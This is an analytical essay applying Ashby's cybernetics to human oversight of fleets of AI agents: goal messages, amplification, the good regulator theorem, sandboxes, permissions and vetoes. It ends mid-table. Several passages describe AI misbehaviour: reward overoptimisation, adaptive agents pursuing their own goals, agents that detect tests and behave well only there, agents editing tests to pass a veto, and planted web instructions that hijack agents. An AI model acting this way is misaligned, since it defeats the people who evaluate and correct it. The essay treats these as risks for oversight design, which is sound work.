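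The total grows in proportion to M because each task in the proof has its own private information, so agreement on one task doesn't help with the next. Real wishes are rarely so unconnected. Someone who explains why a medical record must stay private has also explained much of how to treat a bank statement. The bound therefore applies to the number of *distinct* things people want, much as requisite variety depends on the number of disturbances that need different responses. If human values turn out to be a very long list of unrelated items, the message will have to be long, however it is phrased.

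A gap in ability between a human and an AI may increase how much they need to communicate. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) models a human and an AI that can distinguish different numbers of situations, and derives a minimum rate of communication from the AI to the human, equal to the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers. If the AI distinguished 1,024 situations and the human 16, the minimum would be 10 − 4 = 6 bits at each step. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet estimate these numbers for real systems. The bound concerns what the AI has to tell the human, but it also matters for setting goals, because a person can't ask for one outcome over another without being able to tell them apart. The extra communication doesn't help, however, if the person wouldn't care about the difference even after hearing it explained.

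### A constitution as a goal message

AI companies now write long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a document of roughly 23,000 words that it uses to train its Claude models. The 2023 version had fewer than 3,000. At Ashby's estimate of about ten bits a word, the new constitution carries about 230,000 bits, and the general could dictate it in under eight hours.

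That is very little for a document that has to apply to more situations than anyone could list. It can be short because it relies on what the model already knows. The constitution mostly explains Anthropic's reasons and asks the model to use its judgement, except for a short list of absolute prohibitions. Where the text is unclear, the model should choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, given those explanations and what it understands of Anthropic's wider intentions. An instruction to read a text in its spirit takes only a few words, but a reader has to know a great deal about people already to follow it.

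The 230,000 bits also understate what Anthropic has supplied. The model learned the meaning of words such as "honest" and "harm" from an enormous amount of human writing, and further training with examples and ratings shaped how it applies them. No one can tell from the text alone whether the model's judgement will agree with Anthropic's in a case that neither foresaw.

Users share control of the model with Anthropic. The company sets a broad target for all uses, and each user adds a narrower one, often in a sentence or two. Users can be this brief partly because Anthropic has already described its target at length.

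### What happens to things that nobody mentions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a model in which the message leaves out something that the person values. The state of the world has L attributes, and a human wants more of each one. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The human can change the world only through a robot, and can name only J of the attributes in the robot's goal, where J is smaller than L. The robot then improves the named attributes step by step, as far as it can.

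They prove in their first theorem that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the human didn't name will be at its lowest possible value. Suppose an unnamed attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could score better on its goal by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a named one, so the state would not be final. The robot lowers unnamed attributes only because they use resources that could raise named ones.

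This can still leave the human better off if the gains outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives two conditions under which they can't. The first is that the state of the world becomes impossible or undesirable if pushed too far in any direction, as tends to happen when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or is harder to get. The second is that at least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. Then, whichever attributes the human names and whatever method the robot uses, the human's utility eventually drops below any given level, provided the unnamed attribute can fall low enough.

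Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer names only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Some made-up starting values show what follows, if no attribute can fall below zero and the system shifts resources evenly:

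| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The designer's utility first rises from 16 to 20, the highest total possible, then falls to 14.1, below where it began. The score on the two named attributes rises throughout, so anyone who watched only that score would see steady success. In Ashby's terms, regulation succeeds because the system delivers the target that C named, even though C named the wrong one.

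Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. When they optimised a language model to score well with the smaller models, the large model's rating of the results first improved and then got worse. The smaller models were imperfect imitations, which is a looser kind of omission than the one in the theorem, but hard optimisation had much the same effect.

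The theorem's robot optimises only its stated goal, whereas a language model asked to shorten a hospital's waiting list can infer, without being told, that it shouldn't do so by letting patients die. J should therefore count the attributes that the agent actually takes into account, which may be many more than the prompt mentions. This is a good reason to expect fewer crude failures from current agents than the theorem suggests. The reason is weaker for rare or local values that the agent has no way to guess, and it doesn't apply if the agent can infer what people want but pursues only what they literally said. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises without limit. An agent that stopped at "good enough" might never reach the part of the curve where utility falls.

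### Updating the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every unnamed attribute constant. Any gain on the named attributes is then a real gain, but it's hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The other is to let the human revise the goal. At regular intervals, the human looks at the state of the world and keeps the goal, sends a new one or switches the robot off.

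Without further assumptions, revising the goal achieves nothing. In the worst case, the robot gains a tiny amount of a named attribute while destroying a huge amount of an unnamed one before the human can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Revision can help if the robot is assumed to be efficient, meaning that it gives up an unnamed attribute only to gain on a named one. The human should then name the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent. As long as the world stays close enough to its state when the human chose those attributes, any progress toward the goal makes the human better off.

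In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity at the start, because there is so little of either. The designer was right to name them as the goal, but wrong to leave that goal in place after all four attributes had reached 5, when their sensitivities were equal and there was nothing left to gain. A one-bit "stop" signal at that moment would have kept the total at 20.

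The guarantee holds only if the human sends the bit in time. The distance the robot can travel between messages, its speed multiplied by the interval, must stay within the region where the current goal is safe. If the robot becomes 1,000 times faster, the human must check the goal 1,000 times as often, so a weekly review becomes one every ten minutes. The lesson of Ashby's exercise, that the controller's message doesn't grow with the disturbance, therefore applies only when the target is complete. If the target is incomplete, the rate of correction has to keep up with the agents' speed.

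The corrections can be short. Naming five attributes out of 100 takes 26 bits, which the general could dictate in about three seconds, plus the bits needed to say how to weigh them. If the robot can also hold everything else constant, the human only has to name two attributes at a time, the most and least sensitive, which takes 12 bits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this combined method eventually reaches the best possible state, although it requires the difficult assumptions of both remedies. Knowing which attributes to name is harder, because a real person, unlike the human in their proof, doesn't see the whole state of the world at every review or know exactly what each attribute is worth. So people are probably limited more by what they can notice and judge than by what they can say.

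### Goals that change

People also revise goals because they want something new, or because the old goal has become impossible. Chin and colleagues allow for this when they define control as setting and achieving goals. The goals must be attainable but not foregone conclusions, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling it. Goals can also change along the way. Someone who keeps failing to find a job may send more applications or decide to retire early, and both count as setting a goal again. By this definition, people lose control if they can no longer change their orders, even if agents carry out those orders perfectly. Ashby's measure gives the same result, because a C with only one target to choose from has a variety of zero bits, however good R is.

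How much a person must keep saying depends on which goals they set rather than leave to agents. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in levels, from lasting ideals through strategy and tactics down to daily operations. In their example, bad weather closes a road and a delivery company's driver can't complete a route. The company has to set a new sub-goal, such as sending the goods by other means, but it still aims to deliver on time at a reasonable cost. Suppose a firm revises its strategy once a year in 1,000 bits and sets 10,000 operational goals a day at 20 bits each. A director who leaves the operational goals to agents sends only the 1,000 bits a year. Setting them personally would take another 73 million bits, more than half of what the general could dictate in that time.

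The wording of a goal also affects how soon it needs replacing. Ashby points out that a searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles, while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. An operator can say "follow that aircraft" once, but would have to keep sending angles for the whole flight. Likewise, a manager who sets a stock target of "a month's sales" rather than "5,000 units" doesn't have to change it when sales double.

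Specifying methods as well as results takes a longer message and can produce a weaker regulator. Chin and colleagues point out that rules that keep a subordinate in line with the larger goal usually also reduce its effective variety. If the delivery company insists on a particular road, its drivers can't respond when that road closes, even though their trucks could take another. But a subordinate with more options also has more ways to pursue something other than the larger goal.

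### Choosing targets and meeting them

People can let AI do the work of meeting a target (regulation) and still choose the target themselves (control). The passenger in a driverless car chooses the destination, while the car makes thousands of decisions in traffic, some of them matters of life and death. An AI that governed society would choose society's goals too. So "handing over decisions" can mean giving up regulation, control or both, and we can't tell which from the number of decisions the AI makes.

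The distinction gets harder to apply when the goal is vague. Suppose a government asks an AI to draw up a budget that reduces unemployment, and 16 of 1,024 possible budgets would do this equally well. The instruction supplies six of the ten bits needed to pick a budget, and the AI supplies the other four. If the 16 differ only in ways nobody minds, the AI has merely completed a task. But if some close rural hospitals and others raise taxes on the old, the AI's four bits include political choices, even though it did exactly as the government asked and nobody decided to let it govern.

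## Delegated regulators: where the missing variety comes from

In the budget example, the government supplied six of the ten bits and the AI supplied four. A person directing a large agent system may supply a far smaller share. The rest has to come through delegated regulators, which are machines, people or AI systems that handle disturbances on behalf of whoever set the target. The last two chapters of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* explain how someone with little capacity can obtain a regulator with much more.

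### Designing a machine as selecting one

Ashby notes that most disturbances recur. Suppose a draught, sunshine or a cold object may disturb a water-bath, and each needs its own response. A run of 400 such disturbances can take 3⁴⁰⁰ forms, a variety of 634 bits, and a person who chose each response separately would have to supply all 634. But the right response to a draught is the same every time, so a machine that gives each disturbance its proper response can handle the whole run, and any longer one. Selecting that machine takes only 4.8 bits, the same as choosing a set of replies in the three-by-three game.

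Anyone who wants regulation can regulate directly or get a machine to do it. Ashby treats designing, building and buying a machine as the same act, the reduction of many possible machines to one. A shopper who picks one of three radios, a designer who settles on one of three circuits and an owner who sets a three-way switch each select 1.6 bits. To measure a design, he suggests imagining that the designer has to send it by telephone and counting the information that must be sent.

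How much design a machine takes depends on what else it might have been. One exercise uses a penny stamp as the example. The stamp takes about 49,800 bits if it is treated as a picture made of 15,000 dots, each with one of ten intensities. It takes 1.6 bits if it is treated as the Queen's choice from three submitted forms. Both figures are right. The Queen decided which stamp the country got, but other people had already settled nearly everything about how it looked.

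Several parties can share a selection if together they supply enough information. Identifying one card in a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so after a 2-bit selection and a 3-bit selection, at least 0.7 bits are missing. Ashby uses the term supplementation for cases where a second source completes a selection that one party has only partly made. He imagines a husband who rules that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest to his wife, who might narrow the choice to two models and toss a coin. The second source need not know anything about the matter. Roman generals, he notes, made many decisions themselves and left the rest to the flight of the next flock of birds.

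### Power amplifiers

Getting the right machine rather than a wrong one is itself an act of regulation, so the law of requisite variety applies to the maker too. Ashby argues that people can still make a regulator better than themselves, because when a regulator R1 brings a regulator R2 into existence, the capacity of R2 "is not bounded by that of R1".

Ashby explains this with a power amplifier, such as a crane driven by compressed air. The operator pushes a lever one inch with a force of one pound, and a force of 1,000 pounds lifts the load by one inch. The operator's work only moves a valve, and the compressed air supplies the extra energy to lift the load. Energy is conserved both in moving the valve and in lifting the load. Ashby compares the operator to a boy who seems strong only because his father does the lifting.

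The law of requisite variety likewise forbids direct magnification, which would turn ten bits of selection into 10,000 with no other source, but it allows supplementation, in which a person uses ten bits to bring in the other 9,990 from elsewhere. Ashby calls it amplification of regulation when someone uses a small amount of selection to obtain a regulator that then performs a larger amount. In his view, a crane's designer must remember that the crane multiplies nothing, while its user can forget this and enjoy the result.

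### Three examples of amplification

In Ashby's first example, the mains voltage supplying a man's apparatus fluctuates hundreds of times a second, far too fast for him to correct. His catalogue offers a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. Choosing the stabiliser from these three items takes 1.6 bits, and it then keeps his supply steady. If there were 100 fluctuations a second and each needed one bit of correction, the stabiliser would perform over 3 billion bits of selection in a year. Ashby admits that the man's dependence on the manufacturer is blatant, but says it is no more so than a crane driver's dependence on a power supply.

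A thermostat is a clearer example of the arithmetic. Someone needs to bring a water bath back to its proper temperature 100 times a day for a year. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, which is one bit, so the year's corrections take 36,500 bits. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, those 1,000 bits replace 36,500, an amplification of about 36 times. Ashby points out that amplification isn't guaranteed. At these rates, the thermostat saves selection only after ten days, and someone who needed the bath for a week could correct it by hand with 700 bits.

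In another of Ashby's examples, twenty men have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. Adjusting the controls by hand may be too much for them, at 100 rooms each, but they may succeed if they become mechanics who maintain air-conditioners. Ashby gives no figures for the information required, but suppose that each room needs one bit of correction a minute and each room's air-conditioner needs 50 bits of attention a month. In a 30-day month, the men would have to supply about 86 million bits by hand, but only 100,000 as mechanics.

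The missing variety comes from the people who designed and built the air-conditioners, and from the rooms. Each air-conditioner senses the temperature and humidity around it, so this information doesn't have to pass through a mechanic. Ashby adds that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to regulate the rooms at a third level.

Researchers disagree about whether further levels help. Joslyn (1993), in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy*, quotes the systems theorist Arvid Aulin's claim that weaker and less certain regulators need more levels above them to achieve the same result. *The ECCO System*, a dissertation on control in organisations, objects that if the regulators know enough between them, it is more efficient to connect them directly, so that each can veto choices that upset its own part of the work. Both views fit Ashby's account if the value of a new level depends on the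 information it adds. The doctor knows things about illness that the mechanics don't, but a supervisor who knows only what the mechanics know can't supplement them.

*The CASE Framework* treats amplification as multiplication by a gain G, and requires that V_human × G ≥ V_agents at the busiest moment as well as on average. The formula is acceptable as bookkeeping, but it could suggest that tools enlarge the person's own variety. In the thermostat example, G is 36.5 over a year, 1 over ten days and 0.1 on the first day, although neither the person nor the thermostat has changed. G also doesn't show who or what supplied the other bits.

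According to Ashby, mammals owe their learning ability to the same two-stage method. Genes have too little capacity to specify every response an adult will need, so they specify some basic regulators. These develop the brain's cortex through experience, so much of the adult's variety comes from the environment. AI developers do something similar when they write a learning procedure and let a model acquire most of its abilities from data. Ashby hoped that people might one day use their powers of regulation to form a regulator "of much more than human capacity" that could deal with the ills of society.

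### A thousand agents and a short brief

In a hypothetical system, a thousand agents each make 100 decisions an hour, and each decision is a choice among eight equally likely options, which takes three bits to specify. If the decisions are independent, specifying them all takes 300,000 bits an hour. A person who supplies 10 bits a second can send 36,000 bits in that time, enough to specify 12 per cent of the decisions. That would leave no time to find out what the decisions are about. If the person instead spends 200 seconds on a brief of 2,000 bits, about 298,000 bits, or over 99 per cent, must come from elsewhere, even if every bit of the brief bears on that hour's work.

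A short brief can still affect every decision. "Always take the cheapest option" settles all 100,000 of them, if there are no ties. But a 2,000-bit brief can distinguish only 2²⁰⁰⁰ cases, and the agents' decisions can combine in 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways. Like the man with the catalogue, the person chooses from a limited list of patterns of behaviour whose details come from someone or something else. Under the cheapest-option rule, most of those details come from the prices that the agents look up.

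The person's target may not require all 300,000 bits either. It does if only one of the eight options is acceptable in each decision. But if seven are acceptable, avoiding the bad one takes 0.19 bits per decision, or about 19,000 bits an hour. The person could send that much if they had some way of knowing which option was bad.

For agents built on language models, many of the missing bits come from training data. A model replying to an angry customer has learned from many other letters how people apologise and what they expect to hear. The developer adds more by choosing which examples to train on and which answers to reward. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that human subordinates absorb the background reasons for a task through socialisation and conversation, whereas people must spell out these reasons for an AI agent in advance, in a form that the agent can follow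 and people can later inspect. This seems too strong for reasons that most people share, since these appear many times in the human writing that agents are trained on. But it is right about reasons specific to one firm, such as a client's dislike of telephone calls, which the training data will not contain.

The environment supplies more of the missing variety while the agents work, through files, prices, error messages and replies from other people. These inputs are like the air-conditioner's reading of the room, and they are the only source of information about current disturbances. Anyone who can write to the environment can also add to them. A stranger may plant an instruction in a web page for agents to find, and an agent that obeys it lets the stranger make part of the selection.

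Chance supplies the remaining variety. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same brief can lead to different decisions. Ashby calls a source random if it is unconnected to the matter in hand, so the digits of π could serve as random numbers for an agricultural experiment. Chance can complete any selection but, by the entropy form of the law, random responses remove none of the disturbance's variety. *The ECCO System* reports that Aulin interprets H(R|D) as the regulator's ignorance of how to respond, which cancels an equal amount of the regulator's variety. An agent that narrows eight options to two and then guesses has three bits of variety and one bit of ignorance, so it regulates with two bits. The guess does no harm if the two options are equally good words, but it may if they are medicines.

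### Does the rest serve the person's target?

All of these sources can complete the agents' decisions, but none is certain to do so as the person wants. The comparison with cranes fails here, because coal can replace the driver's effort without affecting where the load goes, whereas the source of a selection can affect what is selected. If the man with the catalogue orders the television set, he makes a selection of the same size as if he had ordered the right item, but his voltage keeps fluctuating. The thermostat with swapped wires likewise makes 36,500 one-bit selections a year, but all of them are wrong.

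Supplementation therefore supplies enough variety, but the person still has to choose the right regulator, and extra variety doesn't make up for a bad choice. A regulator without knowledge has to try actions blindly, as Principia Cybernetica Web (1992) points out, and the more varied the disturbances, the less likely those actions are to be adequate. Ashby warned in a later paper that "most organizations are bad ones", and that people must search for the good ones and define in each case what "good" means.

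The difficulty grows when the regulator adapts, because an adaptive regulator works towards its own goals, which may differ from those of the person who set it going. *The ECCO System* calls this the "Frankenstein effect". In its model, each action has one effect on the system and another on the regulator. When the two sets of goals conflict, the regulator follows its own, and otherwise it follows the person's. Such an agent may look obedient nearly all the time. If one decision in 1,000 involved a conflict, the thousand agents in the example would make 100 decisions an hour against the person's wishes.

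The dissertation's remedy is to arrange things so that whatever is good for the system is also good for the regulator, or at least does it no harm, as a firm tries to do through pay and promotion. This requires knowing what the regulator wants. The dissertation considers that manageable because the people in an organisation have much the same needs. We can't assume the same of AI agents. Their developers try to give them suitable goals through training, and a person choosing between agents needs to find out, among other things, whether the training has worked.

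### Testing by groups

One reply is that choosing takes much less work than it seems to. Ashby asks how long it would take to find one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ he estimates are in the visible universe. A machine that checked a million atoms a second would need more than 10⁵⁷ centuries. But if the searcher can ask which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, the search takes just over four minutes at one question a second.

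The same trick can work for machines. Ashby considers one with 50 inputs, each of which can take 25 values. That gives about 10⁷⁰ possible settings, too many for anyone to try. But if each input affects only its own part of the machine, one can find the right value for each part separately, in at most 1,250 trials. Ashby calls such a machine reducible, and thinks that most things on Earth are largely reducible. Turning a page, for example, doesn't change the lights or move the table. A company could likewise test an agent system's handling of invoices separately from its handling of refunds, if what it does with one doesn't affect the other.

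Suppose a person has 1,024 candidate regulators and only one is good. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. The person can run the same test on all the candidates and discard those that fail, rather than examine them one at a time. If the good one always passes and each test eliminates half of the remaining bad ones, the chance that a bad one is left after 20 tests is about 1 in 1,000.

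All this relies on getting true answers. Ashby's searcher can always tell which half contains the atom. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,023 bad regulators behave well in every test. However many tests the person runs, eleven candidates will remain, and a random pick among them will be right one time in eleven. The missing 3.5 bits have to come from something that distinguishes the eleven, such as how their developers trained them, what goes on inside them, or how they behave when nobody is testing them.

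A bad regulator can pass a test without deceiving anyone. One that fails once in 10,000 decisions has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a test of 1,000 decisions without a fault. A thousand such agents, together making 100,000 decisions an hour, would fail about ten times an hour. A longer test would expose them. Deception is harder to detect, because a longer test wouldn't expose an agent that could tell tests from real work and behaved well only in tests.

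*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that a point-in-time audit can't be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, because it acts once while the fleet keeps producing new behaviour. A single act of selection can be enough for years if the regulator and the disturbances it meets stay the same, as with Ashby's thermostat. But agents may receive updates or new tools, and their work may change, so a good choice may not stay good. *The ECCO System* gives the example of field mice, which freeze when they sense danger. This reflex protected them from owls, which hunt largely by noticing movement, but it killed them when experimenters put them on grids and gave them electric shocks.

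### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) states in its title a requirement for all good regulators, which would make it easier to choose one. Yampolskiy uses this theorem to argue that people can't control a superintelligence. The paper has over 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which adds that people disagree about whether the paper shows what its title claims.

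The proof concerns the system's state S, the regulator's response R and the outcome Z. As in Ashby's games, a table gives the outcome for each pair of state and response. Each state occurs with a fixed probability, and the regulator's behaviour is defined by the probability of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, H(Z).

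Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome a and sometimes one that leads to b. Across all states, a occurs 60 per cent of the time and b 40 per cent, so H(Z) is 0.97 bits. If the regulator gives the first response slightly more often in that state, a might rise to 70 per cent and b fall to 30, which lowers H(Z) to 0.88 bits. The original regulator was therefore not optimal. So all the responses an optimal regulator gives in the same state must lead to the same outcome. We can then keep one response for each state and drop the others without changing the outcomes. This leaves a mapping from S to R, a rule that gives exactly one response for each state.

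This mapping is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. The regulator's actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping". R's winning rule in the three-by-three game is a model of D in this sense. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and that others may do just as well while being "unnecessarily complex". They add that if the probabilities of the states change over time, the model has to change with them. Still, they conclude that good regulation requires making a model, which engineers had thought optional.

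That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model, however complex the system. So would one that gave the same response in every state, if that response always worked. He also points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* judges the main theorem correct but trivial.

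Success is also defined oddly, as low entropy, which means only that the outcome hardly varies. A heater that holds a room at a steady 40°C is therefore as good as one that holds it at 20°C. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* made this objection, and its author replied that a narrow spread is not sufficient for reaching a goal but is often necessary. A heating system that let the temperature wander between −25°C and 75°C could average 25°C and still be useless.

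### Repairs to the theorem

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator sees only some data about the system and tries to get the best expected result, so it has an actual goal instead of just low entropy. Its best response then depends only on the probability of each system state given the data. If two sensor readings imply the same probabilities, the simplest optimal regulator treats them alike. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the matching result for entropy and allows outcomes to depend partly on chance. Both results describe only behaviour, so a regulator that acts as if it had worked out the probabilities might instead be using a list of stored answers.

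In the second step, Wentworth asks when a regulator must actually hold a model inside it. He finds four conditions that are together sufficient:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. It receives information in at least two instalments, and has to remember what it needs from the first until it decides.
3. Memory is costly, so it stores as little as it can.
4. The later information can set it many different tasks, enough that any difference in what it knows about the system matters for at least one of them.

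Suppose an agent reads an inspection log for eight machines, each equally likely to be working or broken, and then loses access to the log. If people will only ask about machine 3, the agent needs to store one bit. If they may ask about any of the eight, it must store eight bits, one for each machine. It can forget the rest of the log, such as the inspector's name. The stored bits are a model in the ordinary sense, since they represent only the condition of the machines.

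General-purpose AI agents come fairly close to some of these conditions, because they learn before they receive their tasks, and those tasks vary widely. But they aren't optimal, and they may store far more than they need. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect such agents to contain broad models of the world, but it doesn't prove that any particular agent does.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, counting something as a good regulator if it and its environment can start in some condition from which they always stay within a set of acceptable states. The paper proves that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as information arrives. These beliefs may be trivial. For example, a doorstop counts as a good regulator with one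 belief that never changes, as does a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice that designers must always begin by building a model. In their account, the observer also chooses which states are acceptable, since no physical property of the regulator determines them.

*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) connects the theorem with current AI research. It proposes that an AI system could use a compressed model of the world as its regulator, while a further internal model watches the system and supervises the regulation. It also describes where a close match between regulator and system breaks down. In one example, disturbances build up and arrive in bursts, like avalanches on a sandpile, and the regulator can recover only if enough time passes between bursts. *Requisite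 Complexity*, a modern commentary on the 1970 paper by the physicist James Crutchfield, stresses that chaotic and self-organising systems are inherently hard to predict. A regulator may therefore need a model and still be wrong much of the time.

### Where the model has to be

These results don't require the person to have a detailed model of everything the agents deal with. Whatever chooses the individual responses needs the information those responses depend on. An air-conditioner has to track the temperature of its room, while the mechanic has to recognise a faulty air-conditioner. The man with the catalogue must know which item steadies the voltage but needn't know how it does so.

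A regulator with detailed information close to a disturbance can act before the disturbance causes an error. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from regulators that respond to the error it produces. A cow in a cold wind senses the cold at its skin and generates heat before its blood cools. If it responded only to a fall in blood temperature, its regulation could never be perfect, because an error would have to occur before each correction. Similarly, an agent that reads a supplier's warning can reorder before the stock runs out, whereas a manager who sees only the stock figures has to wait for them to drop.

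The person must model the agents well enough to tell those that serve the target from those that don't. Giving the agents a better model of the world doesn't reduce this need. By Wentworth's fourth condition, an agent ready for many tasks must keep information that would help with any of them, including tasks the person would never set. Its knowledge of a warehouse would be equally useful for filling orders and for stealing the stock. A person who chooses such an agent therefore has to learn what it is trying to do, which is much harder to observe than whether an air-conditioner is broken.

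## Setting limits: reducing what has to be regulated

A person can restrict an agent's actions without knowing what it is trying to do. An agent that knows a warehouse well enough to steal the stock can't steal much if it can send lorries only to existing customers. In Ashby's inequality, a limit like this reduces the variety that the regulator has to meet and leaves the regulator's own variety unchanged.

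Ashby thought this especially important for very large systems. If a regulator's capacity is fixed, rearranging its internal parts cannot increase the total amount of regulation, only change where it is applied. An ecologist, for example, may have to choose between controlling viral and bacterial infections. Another option is to lower the standard for an acceptable outcome, though Ashby calls this "somewhat trivial". Otherwise, regulation can succeed only if the disturbances have less variety than they seemed to have.

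### Attenuation and amplification

In his management book *Brain of the Firm*, first published in 1972, Stafford Beer calculated how much variety a company would face if it tried to plan for everything. He took a small firm with 300 inputs and 300 outputs, each either on or off. The inputs can form 2³⁰⁰ patterns, and a rule book that gave a response to every pattern would take more than 10⁹² bits. By his reckoning, a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for a billion years at the limits of physics, couldn't process that much. Yet firms do function, so Beer concludes that they must be "chopping down variety on a mammoth scale".

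Beer's followers use the term "attenuation" for reducing the variety that a manager has to regulate. Its counterpart, amplification, increases the variety of responses available to the manager, for instance through staff or tools. *The CASE Framework* describes Beer's model of organisations as layers of attenuation and amplification.

Attenuation can limit what happens or only what people hear about it. In the early 1970s, Beer helped Chile's government build a system that turned production figures into simple ratios and discarded any that stayed within normal chance variation. About 400 enterprises were involved by late 1972. The filter gave managers much less to read, and Beer meant it to warn them of trouble early enough to prevent it, but the factories could still go wrong in as many ways as before. Limiting what agents can do is the stronger kind of attenuation, because the events it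 rules out never happen and so never need to be reported.

In *nice way and nasty way*, Dan Davies (2026) lists three options for a controller whose system is becoming more complicated: get smarter, make the system simpler, or give up controlling it in so much detail. Davies calls the second option "industrialisation" and warns against dismissing it for sounding dumb. He thinks many people who pretend to get smarter are really taking the third option, for example by hiring professional managers and delegating to them.

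Davies states the stronger form of the law, which leaves out buffering, so a more complicated system doesn't always require a choice among his options. When it does, people directing AI agents can combine those options. For example, a company that lets agents handle refunds gives up detailed control of each refund, and can also simplify the agents' work by capping refunds at £50.

### Barriers, vetoes, constraints and separate parts

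A sandbox, a restricted area in which the operating system confines a program, is the closest equivalent to a tortoise's shell for an AI agent. Like the shell, it doesn't need a different response to each threat. Course slides from UT Austin describe such boundaries as limits that "hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing". According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox applies to a command and every process the command starts.

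A barrier protects only against particular disturbances. Ashby points out that a pencil standing on its flat end will survive a tilt of one degree but may fall over at five. A sandbox that lets an agent write to only one folder will protect the other folders, but the agent can still fill its own folder with faulty code. The barrier may also be missing. According to Anthropic, administrators who rely on Claude Code's sandbox for security can change a setting to make a missing sandbox a hard failure.

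Permissions are barriers around particular tools. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can deny the agent a whole tool, which hides it from the model, or block only certain uses of it. The software enforces these rules, whereas instructions in a prompt only influence what the model tries to do. An instruction not to delete files is therefore part of the goal and depends on the agent to understand and follow it, while a permission can stop an agent that tries to delete them. A spending cap can also work regardless of what the agent tries to do, if the bank and not the agent refuses the payment.

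Ashby's second device is the veto. A system of coupled parts can settle into a state only if every part can stay still in it, so any one part can veto a state even if the others could stay there. He built a machine called the homeostat on this principle. One part had four needles, and the other had switches with 781,250 possible settings. The switches, which contained no information about which setting would work, kept moving until the needles were stable near the centre, and then stopped.

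A stop rule does the same for agents. A company might refuse to release any code that fails its tests, and leave the agent to keep trying until something passes. The company doesn't have to know how to write the code, but the rule can't be better than the condition it checks, and an agent that can edit the tests can pass them without fixing anything. Vetoes also accumulate, so if ten independent checks each accept 90 per cent of proposals, only 35 per cent get through all ten. Stopping is useful only if there is a safe state to stop in, which an agent halfway through moving a customer's records may not have.

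*The CASE Framework* suggests a gradual version, which gives agents a budget for poor decisions and reduces their autonomy as they use it up. This avoids an abrupt halt, but someone has to recognise the poor decisions to count them.

Discovering a constraint, unlike adding a barrier or a veto, reduces what has to be regulated without changing anything in the world. Ten things that may each go wrong seem to produce 1,024 combinations, or ten bits. If a power cut causes all ten failures and nothing else does, there are only two combinations, everything working or everything broken, and one bit of response may be enough. Ashby says such a discovery can turn "regulation impossible" into "regulation possible".

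A designer can limit variety by choosing a narrow task domain where a constraint already holds, rather than imposing a new one. An agent that only answers questions about train times meets far less variety than one that answers any question from passengers, because the timetable has already fixed most of what can come up. The constraint may not always hold. During a strike, for example, passengers will ask the timetable agent about refunds, hotels and replacement buses.

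The last device is to split a system into loosely coupled parts, which makes it reducible in Ashby's sense. The cattle in a herd, for example, affect one another much less than the limbs of a single cow do. Ashby argued that if every variable affected every other, regulation would be impossible and no organised life could last. Suppose ten agents can each be in any of 100 states. If they don't affect one another, a person can check each agent separately, for a total of 1,000 states. If each agent's behaviour depends on all the others, there are 10²⁰ joint states to check.

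Separate workspaces keep agents closer to the first case. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a check that lets Claude Code send changes only to its assigned branch, a parallel copy of the code that doesn't affect the main version until someone merges the two. This keeps one agent's mistake out of the others' work for a while. Agents may still be coupled in less obvious ways. *The CASE Framework* cites reviews that warn of feedback through shared memory and tools, and of correlated failures among agents built on the same model. Separate workspaces don't prevent correlated failures, because copies of a model can make the same mistake independently.

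### What one rule removes

A very short limit can exclude many actions. Suppose an agent can read, edit, delete or upload any of 1,024 files, which are divided equally among 16 folders. The agent then has 4,096 possible actions, so specifying one takes 12 bits.

| Rule | Bits needed to state it | Actions left | Bits removed over 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
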